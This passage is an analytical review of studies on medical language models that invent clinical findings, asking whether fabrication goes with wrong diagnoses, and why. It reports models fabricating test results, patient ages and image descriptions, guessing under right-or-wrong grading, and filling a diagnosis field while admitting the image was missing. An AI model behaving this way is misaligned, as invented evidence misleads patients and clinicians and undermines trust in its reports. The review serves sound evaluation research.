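Overlapping definitions are an even bigger problem in the textbook study, *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) generated questions from passages in public-domain textbooks, and clinicians ranked eight models' answers and labelled each one bad, okay or good. Models with lower hallucination rates tended to get better labels, though the rank correlation (ρ = −0.71) was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The correlation was slightly stronger (−0.78) on negatively worded questions, such as which drug is *not* safe.

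The clinicians rated usefulness, not diagnosis. More importantly, the definition of hallucination covers output that is inaccurate, irrelevant or unfaithful to the instructions, as well as fabricated information. A wrong answer therefore counts as a hallucination and also gets a bad label, so we should expect the two measures to correlate. Other features of the study probably weakened the correlation. Colelough and colleagues chose the models because they had scored highest on the same questions, which narrows the range, and the clinicians hardly agreed on how to rank them (agreement of 0.06 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It is unclear how far these effects cancel out.

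Colelough and colleagues also report that hallucination fell from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion, while bad labels fell from 15.4% to 4.1%. The six models they name all have more than one billion parameters, and the other two are anonymous, so the source of the one-billion figures is unclear. But if both error rates fall this much with size, size could account for most of the correlation.

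The radiology study defines hallucination in a way much closer to fabrication, and it reports enough data to check, model by model, whether less fabrication goes with better diagnosis. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 180 images, divided equally between X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Each model saw each image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, giving 2,520 answers. Two radiologists marked an answer as a hallucination if it described a finding that was clearly absent from the image, or if it mistook the type of scan or the part of the body. Nearly all the hallucinations were descriptions of absent findings, and mistakes about the scan or the body part occurred in only 4.6% of answers.

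| Model | Correct, image only | Correct, with context | Hallucination, image only | Hallucination, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0** | 22% | 36% | 60% | 43% |
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 13% | 33% | 84% | 61% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 12% | 27% | 84% | 73% |
| **Google Vision AI** | 9% | 23% | 87% | 72% |
| **Perplexity AI** | 10% | 19% | 87% | 79% |
| **LLaVA-Med** | 2% | 19% | 82% | 65% |
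| **LLaVA** | 6% | 11% | 86% | 79% |

Across both conditions, the models gave the right diagnosis in 17.3% of answers and hallucinated in 74.4%. These absolute figures are weak evidence about current systems, because the models are old and were tested on single images with no answer options. The paper itself cites a radiology board exam on which newer models scored about 75%, slightly above the average human candidate.

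Across the seven models, overall accuracy and hallucination correlate at about −0.78. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.97 to −0.07. The correlation also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0, which was best on both measures. Without it, the correlation shrinks to −0.46. LLaVA-Med, a model with biomedical training, fits the pattern worst. It hallucinated about as often as ChatGPT-4o (73.6% against 72.8%) but was right less than half as often (10.6% against 23.3%).

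When the prompt included context, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0% and hallucination fell from 81.4% to 67.4%. (The paper's text gives 83.5% for the first hallucination figure, but its count of 1,026 out of 1,260 answers works out to 81.4%.) Every model improved on both measures, and the models that gained the most in accuracy also reduced hallucination the most, with a correlation of about 0.90 between the two improvements. ChatGPT-4o improved most on both measures and LLaVA least. Differences in general capability cannot easily explain this, because each model is compared with itself. However, the prompt with context also differed by asking which finding had led to the diagnosis.

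Von der Stück and colleagues doubt that context helped the models to look more carefully. With context, the models often explained their diagnosis by the patient's symptoms or age and mentioned no specific feature of the image. The researchers infer that text was replacing visual reasoning. If they are right, both scores could improve without any model interpreting the images better. The radiologists had picked each image because it clearly showed the decisive abnormality, so a model that correctly guesses the disease from the complaint and then lists the usual signs will describe findings that are in the image. If it guesses wrong, it will describe findings that are not there. The models were good at matching findings to their own diagnoses. The radiologists judged 79.6% of the descriptions plausible for the diagnosis given, whether or not the image showed them, and about 95% for Gemini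 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o. (The text of the paper gives 70.2% overall, but that total leaves out LLaVA-Med's 118 plausible descriptions.)

In that account, the diagnosis comes first and leads to the fabrication. The figures would also fit a simpler explanation, because in imaging the finding and the diagnosis are often the same thing. For example, ChatGPT-4o described a compression fracture on a scan of a normal spine, and that single mistake counts as both a fabricated finding and a wrong diagnosis.

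### The gastrointestinal cases

Written case records make it easier to distinguish fabrication from diagnostic error, because a reader can check whether a symptom or test is in the text without first diagnosing the patient. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms from printed Chinese casebooks. The team, which is not the one behind ClinMM-Bench, excluded any case available online, which lowers the risk that a model had seen it in training. Each model answered every case four times, giving 1,876 responses. Each time, the model listed several possible diagnoses and picked the most likely one. Accuracy is the share of responses in which that pick was right or very close.

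Two pairs of physicians compared every response with the record and marked any fabricated symptom, examination, drug history or similar detail. These errors fit the strict definition of fabrication almost exactly, and the raters agreed unusually well (kappa 0.91). They found fabrication in 685 responses (36.5%).

Models that fabricated less did not always diagnose better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate (48.9%) and fabricated least (21.3%), but Gemini 1.5 Pro fabricated most (62.7%) and still diagnosed correctly in 24.6% of responses, four times as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo (6.0%). It was also more accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro (16.4%), which fabricated less. This is only one case of an upgrade improving diagnosis while worsening fabrication, but if general capability drove both, they should have improved together.

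Yang and colleagues report a negative correlation between the number of hallucinations and accuracy (r = −0.458, p = 0.014). The correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.356, p = 0.063) for a looser measure, whether the list of possible diagnoses contained a correct or useful one. The team plotted each model once per round, which makes 28 points, and p = 0.014 is correct if those points are independent. But they come from seven models tested four times on the same 67 cases, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Accuracy ranged over 43 percentage points between models, while no model's accuracy moved by more than 12 points between rounds, so the later rounds add little new information.

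A confidence interval makes the cost visible. The standard method converts r to a quantity z whose error depends only on the number of points, n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = −0.458, z is −0.495. With 28 points the standard error is 0.2, so 1.96 standard errors either side gives a range for z of −0.887 to −0.103, which converts back to a correlation between −0.71 and −0.10. With seven points the standard error is 0.5, the range for z is −1.475 to 0.485, and the correlation could be anything from −0.90 to 0.45. The p-value becomes 0.30. The number of independent observations is between seven and 28, but it must be much closer to seven because the rounds differ so little. The result is therefore compatible with a very strong negative link, no link, or a moderate positive one.

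Yang and colleagues also tested whether the two errors occur in the same responses, using phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no measures. Phi ranged from 0 to 0.128 across the models. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's value was statistically significant, and even with only seven such tests, at least one would be significant by chance about 30% of the time. The raters agreed well, so noisy grading is unlikely to explain such low values. Difficult cases alone might have been expected to produce some overlap between the two errors, but there was very little.

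A general weakness in some models could explain a link between fabrication and misdiagnosis that appears across models but not within single responses. The link would be harder to explain if invented findings caused the wrong diagnoses, because if that happened often, the two errors would tend to occur in the same responses. Yang and colleagues observed that the fabricated details often supported the diagnosis the model had chosen, and a model can invent support for a correct diagnosis as easily as for a wrong one.

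## How often does a correct diagnosis rest on invented evidence?

In a 2026 benchmark, more than half of the answers from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, chose an acceptable level of urgency but were also flagged for invented clinical details. It is unknown how many correct answers depend on such details, because researchers usually publish a total for each error, not the number of answers that contain both errors. That number can't be calculated from model averages, as four hypothetical models with 100 cases each illustrate.

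| | Fabrication | Wrong diagnosis | Both | Both, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 20 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| **Model Q** | 40 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| **Model R** | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| **Model S** | 50 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Within both P and Q, fabrication and misdiagnosis occur together at least twice as often as expected by chance. This link is not visible in the two models' averages, because Q fabricates twice as often as P but misdiagnoses no more often. In R and S, a fabricated finding does not make a wrong diagnosis more likely, although their averages suggest a link because S is much worse than R on both measures.

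Pooling R's and S's answers would create a statistical link between fabrication and misdiagnosis, just as mixing easy and hard cases does. Both errors would occur in 32 of 200 cases, against 24 expected by chance. In the gastrointestinal cases studied by Yang, Li and colleagues, the two errors rarely occurred in the same response, which is closer to the pattern in R and S than in P and Q.

### Right urgency, invented details

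In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT Health with four small open-weight models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The models chose among four levels, from monitoring at home to immediate emergency care. The 78 test cases formed 39 pairs. One case in each pair gave only the symptoms, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results.

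Triage is easier to get right than diagnosis, because a model can choose the right urgency even when its diagnosis is wrong. The scoring was also lenient, since either of two neighboring levels counted as correct in 34 of the 78 cases. A program that always chose the second most urgent level would have scored 61.5%, higher than two of the five models did. ChatGPT Health scored 84.6%. Marimuthu and colleagues took its answers from an earlier, harsher test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

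A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged the explanations and flagged any that introduced a clinical detail missing from the patient's message. It flagged 54 of ChatGPT Health's 78 explanations (69.2%). Only 12 of the 78 answers chose the wrong level, so at least 42 of the flagged explanations must belong to correct answers. In general, if C of N answers are correct and F contain a fabrication, the number with both is at least

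C + F − N

| | Correct level | Flagged explanation | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT Health** | 66 | 54 | 42 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 62 | 44 | 28 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 57 | 45 | 24 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 46 | 52 | 20 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 7B** | 39 | 35 | 0 |

These minimums show that a correct answer can have a flagged explanation, but not that the two are linked. If ChatGPT Health's flags were unrelated to its triage errors, about 46 answers would be both correct and flagged. The actual number could be anywhere from 42, where all of the wrong answers and 64% of the correct ones would have flagged explanations, to 54, where none of the wrong answers and 82% of the correct ones would.

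The flags also cover more than fabrication. Marimuthu and colleagues print two examples, both from Mistral 7B. In one, a patient mentions routine bloodwork without giving results, and the model invents a finding, telling him that his INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is elevated. In the other, a 29-year-old man caring for a six-week-old baby describes crying and suicidal thoughts, and the model suggests postpartum depression. The researchers call this biologically impossible, but fathers can become depressed after a birth. Whether or not the diagnosis is right, the model inferred it from symptoms the man described. Marimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge flags inferences as well as inventions and that it can't reliably catch every fabrication.

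The flags are hardest to interpret for the versions of the cases that included test results. On those versions, the judge flagged 35 of ChatGPT Health's 39 explanations, compared with 19 of 39 on the versions with symptoms alone. Marimuthu and colleagues suggest that the models elaborated on the extra data. But the paper does not make clear whether the judge was given the test results or only the patient's message. If it was given only the message, it would have treated real laboratory values as invented.

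The symptom-only versions avoid that problem. The published figures imply that ChatGPT Health chose a correct level on 30 of the 39, and 19 of the 39 answers were flagged, so at least 10 were both correct and flagged. This smaller minimum would fall to zero if 10 of the 19 flags were for reasonable inferences.

The model may also have made its decision without relying on the invented detail. According to the judge, only 41 of ChatGPT Health's 78 explanations logically supported the level it chose, so at least 25 of its correct choices came with explanations that did not support them. A direct test would be to correct the invented detail and check whether the model changes its answer.

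Marimuthu and colleagues provide less direct evidence. When they limited explanations to two or three sentences, the judge flagged 20 of Gemma 2 9B's explanations instead of 44, while the number of correct answers fell by only three. Gemma evidently didn't need to write down the flagged details to make most of its correct choices, although it could still have assumed them. The model may not have become more careful, since shorter explanations have fewer sentences to flag.

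### Right diagnosis, incomplete evidence

In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored the diagnosis itself and made the models gather the evidence. Each of 15 models received a patient's age, sex and main complaint, then requested one item at a time, such as the medical history or a chest X-ray. Another model played the patient and returned the matching text from the record, or replied that nobody had done the test. After at most ten turns, the diagnosing model had to name a diagnosis and list three pieces of evidence for it.

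The evidence earned 2 points if all three items had come up in the exchange and clearly supported the diagnosis. It earned 1 if only one or two items were valid or the connection was weak, and 0 if the model had invented all of them, if they contradicted the record, or if they were irrelevant to the diagnosis. StrictEQ is the share of the 468 cases in which the evidence earned 2 points. The diagnosis was scored separately from 0 to 2, and accuracy is the share of cases in which it earned 2.

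Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 231 cases correctly (49.36% accuracy), and its evidence earned full marks in 199 cases (42.52% StrictEQ). At least 32 of its correct diagnoses therefore lacked full support. Zhan and colleagues put the share of such diagnoses at approximately 7% of cases, but that is the minimum. All 231 correct diagnoses could have lacked full support if the 199 cases with full marks for evidence were all misdiagnosed. The researchers measured how often diagnosis and evidence both earned full marks, but they show the result only as bars in a chart.

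They call a correct diagnosis without the necessary evidence "hallucinated reasoning". Some of these cases may involve no invented evidence. A model that names the right disease after two requests and cites two decisive findings and one weak one misses full marks for evidence, as would a model that invented a biopsy result.

DeepSeek-V3 had the opposite profile, with a StrictEQ of 54.30% against an accuracy of 46.15%. The paper's table gives the StrictEQ as 50.2%, which is probably correct, because it equals 235 of the 468 cases, while no whole number of cases gives 54.30%. On that figure, at least 19 cases had full marks for evidence but not for diagnosis. This can happen without a serious diagnostic error, since a model that answers "meningitis" when the reference is viral meningitis gets only 1 point for the diagnosis, even if its evidence is faultless. The table shows this profile in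 at least eight of the 15 models, although Zhan and colleagues describe it as confined to a small subset.

The scoring may have favored DeepSeek-V3, which was also the judge and had converted the original cases into structured records. The researchers hid the models' identities from the judge, but it could still have given higher scores to evidence phrased in its own style. The score may also miss some invented evidence. According to the methods, the judge checked each item against the exchange, but the printed instructions only tell it to check whether the case supports the item. If the judge used the whole record, a model could invent a result it had never requested and get credit when that result happened to match the record.

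When the models had to request information instead of reading the full record, their diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points and their evidence score, StrictEQ, fell by 24.36. A model can't legitimately cite a finding it never asked for, so poor questioning could account for much of the difference between the two drops, even if the models invented nothing.

### Diagnosis and reasoning in hospital patients

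A study of real hospital patients found a much closer match between diagnosis and reasoning. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models from 2025 on 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received doctors' notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and wrote down their reasoning. A jury of three of the tested models then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on several measures, including diagnostic accuracy and the quality of the clinical reasoning.

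Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. If the scores had been unrelated and spread evenly over the scale, 24% of the pairs would have differed by that much. Models almost never matched the specialists' diagnosis with reasoning that the jury scored as poor, or reasoned like the specialists but named a quite different disease. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the diagnoses can't come from superficial pattern matching.

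This evidence concerns single answers and comes from more realistic cases than the triage vignettes. Differences between the models explain little of the correlation, because their average diagnosis scores ranged only from 2.91 to 3.36. Differences between patients may explain more, since a hard case lowers both scores. The count of pairs is also unexplained, because ten models and 300 cases allow at most 3,000 pairs, and the paper's results table lists only 2,734 answers.

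The jury scored reasoning by how closely the model's causal explanation and key findings matched the specialists'. A wrong diagnosis would therefore lower both scores almost by definition, as in ClinMM-Bench. A model could also recognize a disease by pattern matching and then write the textbook argument for it, which would often resemble what a specialist wrote.

The jury would probably miss a fabricated finding when scoring the reasoning, because it never saw the patient's record. In one published example, the specialists diagnosed a stroke from sudden weakness on the patient's right side, difficulty speaking, and a CT scan without bleeding. The model's explanation also mentions an elevated troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, and metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. The specialists had the record and gave this reasoning 5 out of 5, so both findings were presumably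 real, but the jury had no way to check them. An invented finding that fitted the diagnosis might leave the score unchanged, or raise it if the specialists had relied on the same finding.

Specialists scored 300 model answers with the record in front of them, and the jury's reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with theirs. A companion paper, *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning* (2026), concludes that such a jury, once adjusted to the specialists' scores, can reliably stand in for them. But a jury that agrees with specialists on overall quality could still miss inventions, which may affect only one sentence of an otherwise good answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that model judges had moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but that their reliability depended heavily on the task, the scoring rules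 and the choice of model.

In the first run, Bassett and colleagues mistakenly gave the models images of the radiology reports that were too small to read, although the scans were intact. When they repeated the run with legible reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and most of the other models improved by less. The researchers ask whether the models had ignored the unreadable reports or hallucinated because of them. The scores don't show which happened, because an answer based on an invented report could lose as many points as one based on the scans alone.

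The inpatient study conflicts less with the triage benchmark than it seems to, because an answer can follow the specialists' reasoning closely and still include a test that nobody ran.

### Unsupported and merely plausible claims

Someone has to check the answer claim by claim to catch such a test. *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* did this for four newer models, each of which wrote reports on 36 patients using blood markers of metabolism, hormones and nutrition. Software extracted 3,035 claims and searched the scientific literature for evidence. It classed 2.7% as unsupported and another 30.2% as plausible, meaning they made biological sense but the software could not verify the full chain of evidence.

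Counting plausible claims as failures would raise the failure rate from 2.7% to 32.9%. The triage judge had no middle category for plausible claims, so it could only flag a reasonable inference or let it pass. The reports averaged 21 claims each, so if unsupported claims occurred independently, about 44% of reports would contain at least one.

The four models had similar rates of unsupported claims, from 1.7% for GPT-5.2 to 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, but they often made different claims. Of all the claims, 61.2% appeared in only one model's output. So different accounts of the same patient can all look well supported, even though they may not all be right.

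The software checked claims against the literature, not the patient's record, so it could also miss a fabrication. If a report told a woman that her low ferritin, a sign of depleted iron, explained her tiredness, the software could rate the claim as supported even if no laboratory had measured her ferritin. But it might rate a cautious interpretation of a real result as only plausible.

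## Why would a model invent findings that the record does not contain?

A model may invent a missing result because clinical documents rarely leave one out, or because its training rewarded answering over admitting that information is missing. Experiments that withhold data show that models often invent what is missing, but the rate ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and the wording of the request. Most of these experiments withhold a whole image, and few remove a single result from a written record, as the toxicology example would require. None of the experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

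### From an empty section to an invented result

According to the gap-filling hypothesis, models invent findings because clinical documents have expected sections, such as toxicology in an autopsy report, and these sections are usually filled in the text that models learn from. A request for a full report, such as the formal coroner's report that Fu and colleagues asked for, calls for the same sections. The model then writes what usually comes next, and the word "Toxicology" is followed more often by "negative" than by a statement that no sample was taken.

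If 95% of the training reports with a toxicology heading gave a result, and 80% of those results were negative, a model that used only the heading would write "negative" with 76% probability and leave the result out with 5% probability. But the model also has the dead man's record, which contains no result, and if it gave this enough weight it would write "not available". The hypothesis must therefore also assume that models learn what a report usually contains much better than they learn to leave a part empty when the source has no information for it.

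Training text may well lead a model to invent findings, because it seldom shows a report beside the notes behind it. Even when it does, the report may go beyond the notes, since the doctor who wrote it had also met the patient. Researchers marked hallucinations in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by models for *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024). A model trained on doctors' summaries like these learns from good clinical writing that contains facts with no visible source, much like the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied.

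A patient's age is a good place to look for gap-filling because clinical summaries nearly always give it and a model can rarely infer it exactly. In an example from *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025), the model Qwen2.5 gave a patient's age as 45 when the hospital report contained no age. *AgenticSum* (2026) includes a summary of a "10-year-old male" whose age and sex the source did not specify. The same summary reported a benign nerve tumor although the pathology result was still pending. The hypothesis predicts these errors, but they are single examples chosen to illustrate types of hallucination. Gap-filling doesn't explain another error in the *AgenticSum* summary, which described a lymph node as cancerous when the source called it potentially benign.

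Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models describe images they never received. They hypothesize that training on images paired with questions rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so models learn to ignore the image and rely on prior knowledge. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, call it inferential, and leave testing it to future work. It also concerns images, and may not apply to information missing from a written record.

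### Why training could favor a guess

Gap-filling explains what a model might write in an empty section, but not why it still invents findings after later training, which developers use partly to reduce such errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that covers both pretraining and later training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, so a model can't work out the ones it has not memorized. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and asked it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their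 more general result compares writing with judging:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration error

The misclassification rate is how often the model mistakes an error for a valid statement, or the reverse, when it judges equal numbers of both. Calibration error measures how much the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and is usually small after pretraining.

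The proof gives a much weaker guarantee of error for a missing toxicology result than for a birthday, even though a particular patient's result may never appear in the training text. A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the formula's second term, valid answers divided by wrong ones, is only about 0.005. For a missing screen, the valid answer is "no result on file" and the wrong ones might be only "negative" and "positive", which makes the term 0.5. With a misclassification rate of 25%, the formula's lower bound on the error rate is then zero. Pretraining may still cause such fabrications, but this proof doesn't show that it must.

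After pretraining, developers adjust the model to perform well and judge it largely by benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

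Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Under right-or-wrong marking, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6. At 80% confidence, the expected score is positive even with the penalty, at 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2.

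The arithmetic shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of a model's fabrication comes from that reward. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI data showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs), but matched it less closely afterwards. This fits the idea that later training disturbs a model's handling of uncertainty, though the data concern answers to exam questions.

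An invented finding usually supports an answer rather than being the answer itself, so a benchmark that grades only the diagnosis will neither reward nor punish it. The incentive to invent findings is stronger when graders also reward a complete argument, as in the forensic case where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a point for not using a negative toxicology result. A model with no such result could avoid a similar deduction by inventing one, if the graders did not check it against the file.

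### Ability to answer and willingness to answer

A model can make few errors because it knows a lot or because it seldom answers:

error rate = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

Suppose Model T attempts 95% of questions and gets 30% of its attempts wrong, while Model U attempts 60% and gets 40% wrong. Of all questions, T answers 66.5% correctly and 28.5% incorrectly, while U answers 36% correctly and 24% incorrectly. U is less accurate on the questions it attempts but makes fewer errors overall because it abstains more. If the errors were fabrications and the correct answers were diagnoses, these results would appear to show a dissociation between fabrication and diagnostic reasoning, even though a difference in how often the models answer is enough to produce U's lower error rate.

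Researchers can remove most of this ambiguity by withholding the information a question depends on. The model then can't base its answer on that information, so if they count every answer as an error, the error rate is the share of questions the model tries to answer. These experiments measure a model's willingness to answer and reveal little about its medical knowledge.

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it fails to recognize the problem, or because it recognizes the problem and answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the difference inside ten small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were not clinical. Some had no known answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others lacked one of the documents needed to work it out. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers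 compared its score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of an abstention:

Δ = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

A positive Δ means that the model leans toward answering. For Qwen 3.5 4B, Δ was 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so the top answering word was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining word. The sign of Δ matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

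Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But they still leaned toward answering 27% of these questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. Nguyen and colleagues, who call hallucination "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure", trace this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Components in earlier layers increase the tendency to answer, and those in later layers reduce it, but often not enough to make the model abstain.

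That goes further than the evidence. If you pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, Δ ranks them correctly about 81% of the time on average. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but it still means roughly one pair in five is ranked incorrectly. Some of the 27% may therefore be questions that the models failed to recognize as unanswerable. Amplifying the components that promote abstention, even a thousandfold, also did not much change how many unanswerable questions the models answered, which is hard to explain if the only problem is that the signal from these components is too weak.

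*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can recognize missing information and still not abstain. In this medical experiment, researchers replaced the images in 60 items from the Italian State Examination with blank ones. The model remarked on the blank image in 35 items but abstained in only four to six, so it noted the problem and still chose an answer in at least 29. Guessing may be sensible in an exam, because the written case often contains enough information for a good guess, but it becomes fabrication when the model describes an image to support its answer.

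### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models produce such descriptions. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 medical and non-medical categories, and sent each question to the models with no image or other instructions. One question asked what type of fracture was visible "in this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

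The questions imply that an image exists. In one respect this makes the result weaker evidence of gap-filling, because a model that names a fracture has accepted the user's false premise as well as invented a finding. But the user never supplied the details of that finding, and the false premise alone doesn't determine them.

Models can also do well on medical benchmarks without images. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with the images. Without them it answered 877 of 2,000 correctly, or 43.9%, about twice the 20% expected from random choice. Asadi and colleagues report that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM don't fit that claim, since its accuracy rose from 37.9% without images to 77.8%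 with them, a gain of 39.9 points. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a test it had not seen.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt explained that the image was missing and asked for the best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models have at least two ways of operating, a cautious one for open guessing and another in which they behave as though the image were there and pick up further patterns in the question. The result does not fit easily with a simple version of the scoring argument, in which fabrication is just a guess by a model that has learned not to abstain, because telling such a model to guess should not make it less accurate. This is only one model, however, and the instruction to guess may have changed how it approached the questions in other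 ways.

The imaging studies that compared models did not establish whether the invention or the diagnosis comes first. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model without an image can either form something like a false picture and answer from that, or answer directly from the text. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to distinguish answers that depended on the image from answers that barely changed when it was removed. On matched pairs of answers, the best classifiers for the smaller model reached 97% accuracy on radiology questions with little accompanying text, but only 71% on MedXpertQA, where the text offers more clues. The researchers suggest that models answer from false pictures more often on the radiology questions and from the text more often on MedXpertQA. The classifiers show that the two kinds of answer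 differ internally, but not that a false picture causes either of them. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave that test to later work.

In one case from *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-5 mini seems more likely to have reached the diagnosis before describing the findings. Given the real chest X-ray, it correctly identified round marks as electrodes on the patient's skin. Given a blank image, it still picked the right answer and described regularly spaced marks outside the lungs. The written case probably pointed to the electrodes, and the model then made up the evidence that an image would have provided.

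### Who the patient is

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most detailed count of diagnoses made without images. Vohra sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each request falsely stated that it had one attachment and asked for a description and final diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole. Most also included one sentence giving the user's age, sex and race. The models answered by filling in a form that let them leave the diagnosis blank.

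Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that the three models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time on average and otherwise refused. None was close to that average, since the rates in Vohra's paper imply that GPT-5.4 named a disease in about half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in under 1%. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a 65-year-old white man with a skin mole, and these made up more than half of its invented diagnoses. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude refused every time. The same change hardly affected GPT-5.4, which named a harmless growth called seborrheic keratosis in 62% of responses about a mole on a 65-year-old woman described as brown, and in 65% of those about a lesion.

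In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the written explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field was still filled in. One such diagnosis was for a suspicious lesion "concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy". All 100 responses also recorded that an image was present, including the 68 whose explanations acknowledged that it was not. This is closer to filling in an empty section than an ordinary misreading is, because the same response contains both a correct statement that the image is missing and an invented entry. Someone who checks only the explanations would count most of Claude's invented diagnoses as refusals.

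Demographic stereotypes, an obvious rival explanation, mainly explain which disease a model chooses. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of its responses to 32-year-old Black patients who asked about a chest X-ray. For a white man of the same age, the most common diagnosis was a collapsed lung. Stereotypes don't explain why Claude diagnosed a white man's mole but refused to diagnose his lesion, or why GPT-5.4 named a disease for 19% of moles when the request didn't describe the patient. Both explanations could be true, because a model that fills gaps with plausible content needs some basis for choosing it, and here it had almost nothing but the description of the patient.

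Vohra notes that stereotypes are hard to distinguish from real differences in how common a disease is. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black adults in the United States. Still, an accurate estimate of risk would not lead a model to name melanoma 94% of the time. Sapio cites a figure from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma. People who ask about a mole may be at higher risk, but most of their moles will still be harmless. But medical writing about an older white man's mole is probably much more likely to concern melanoma, because harmless moles are seldom written up. Asadi and colleagues found a similar bias toward disease when they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent images. This favors an explanation based on typical text over one based on typical patients.

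### Removing facts from written records

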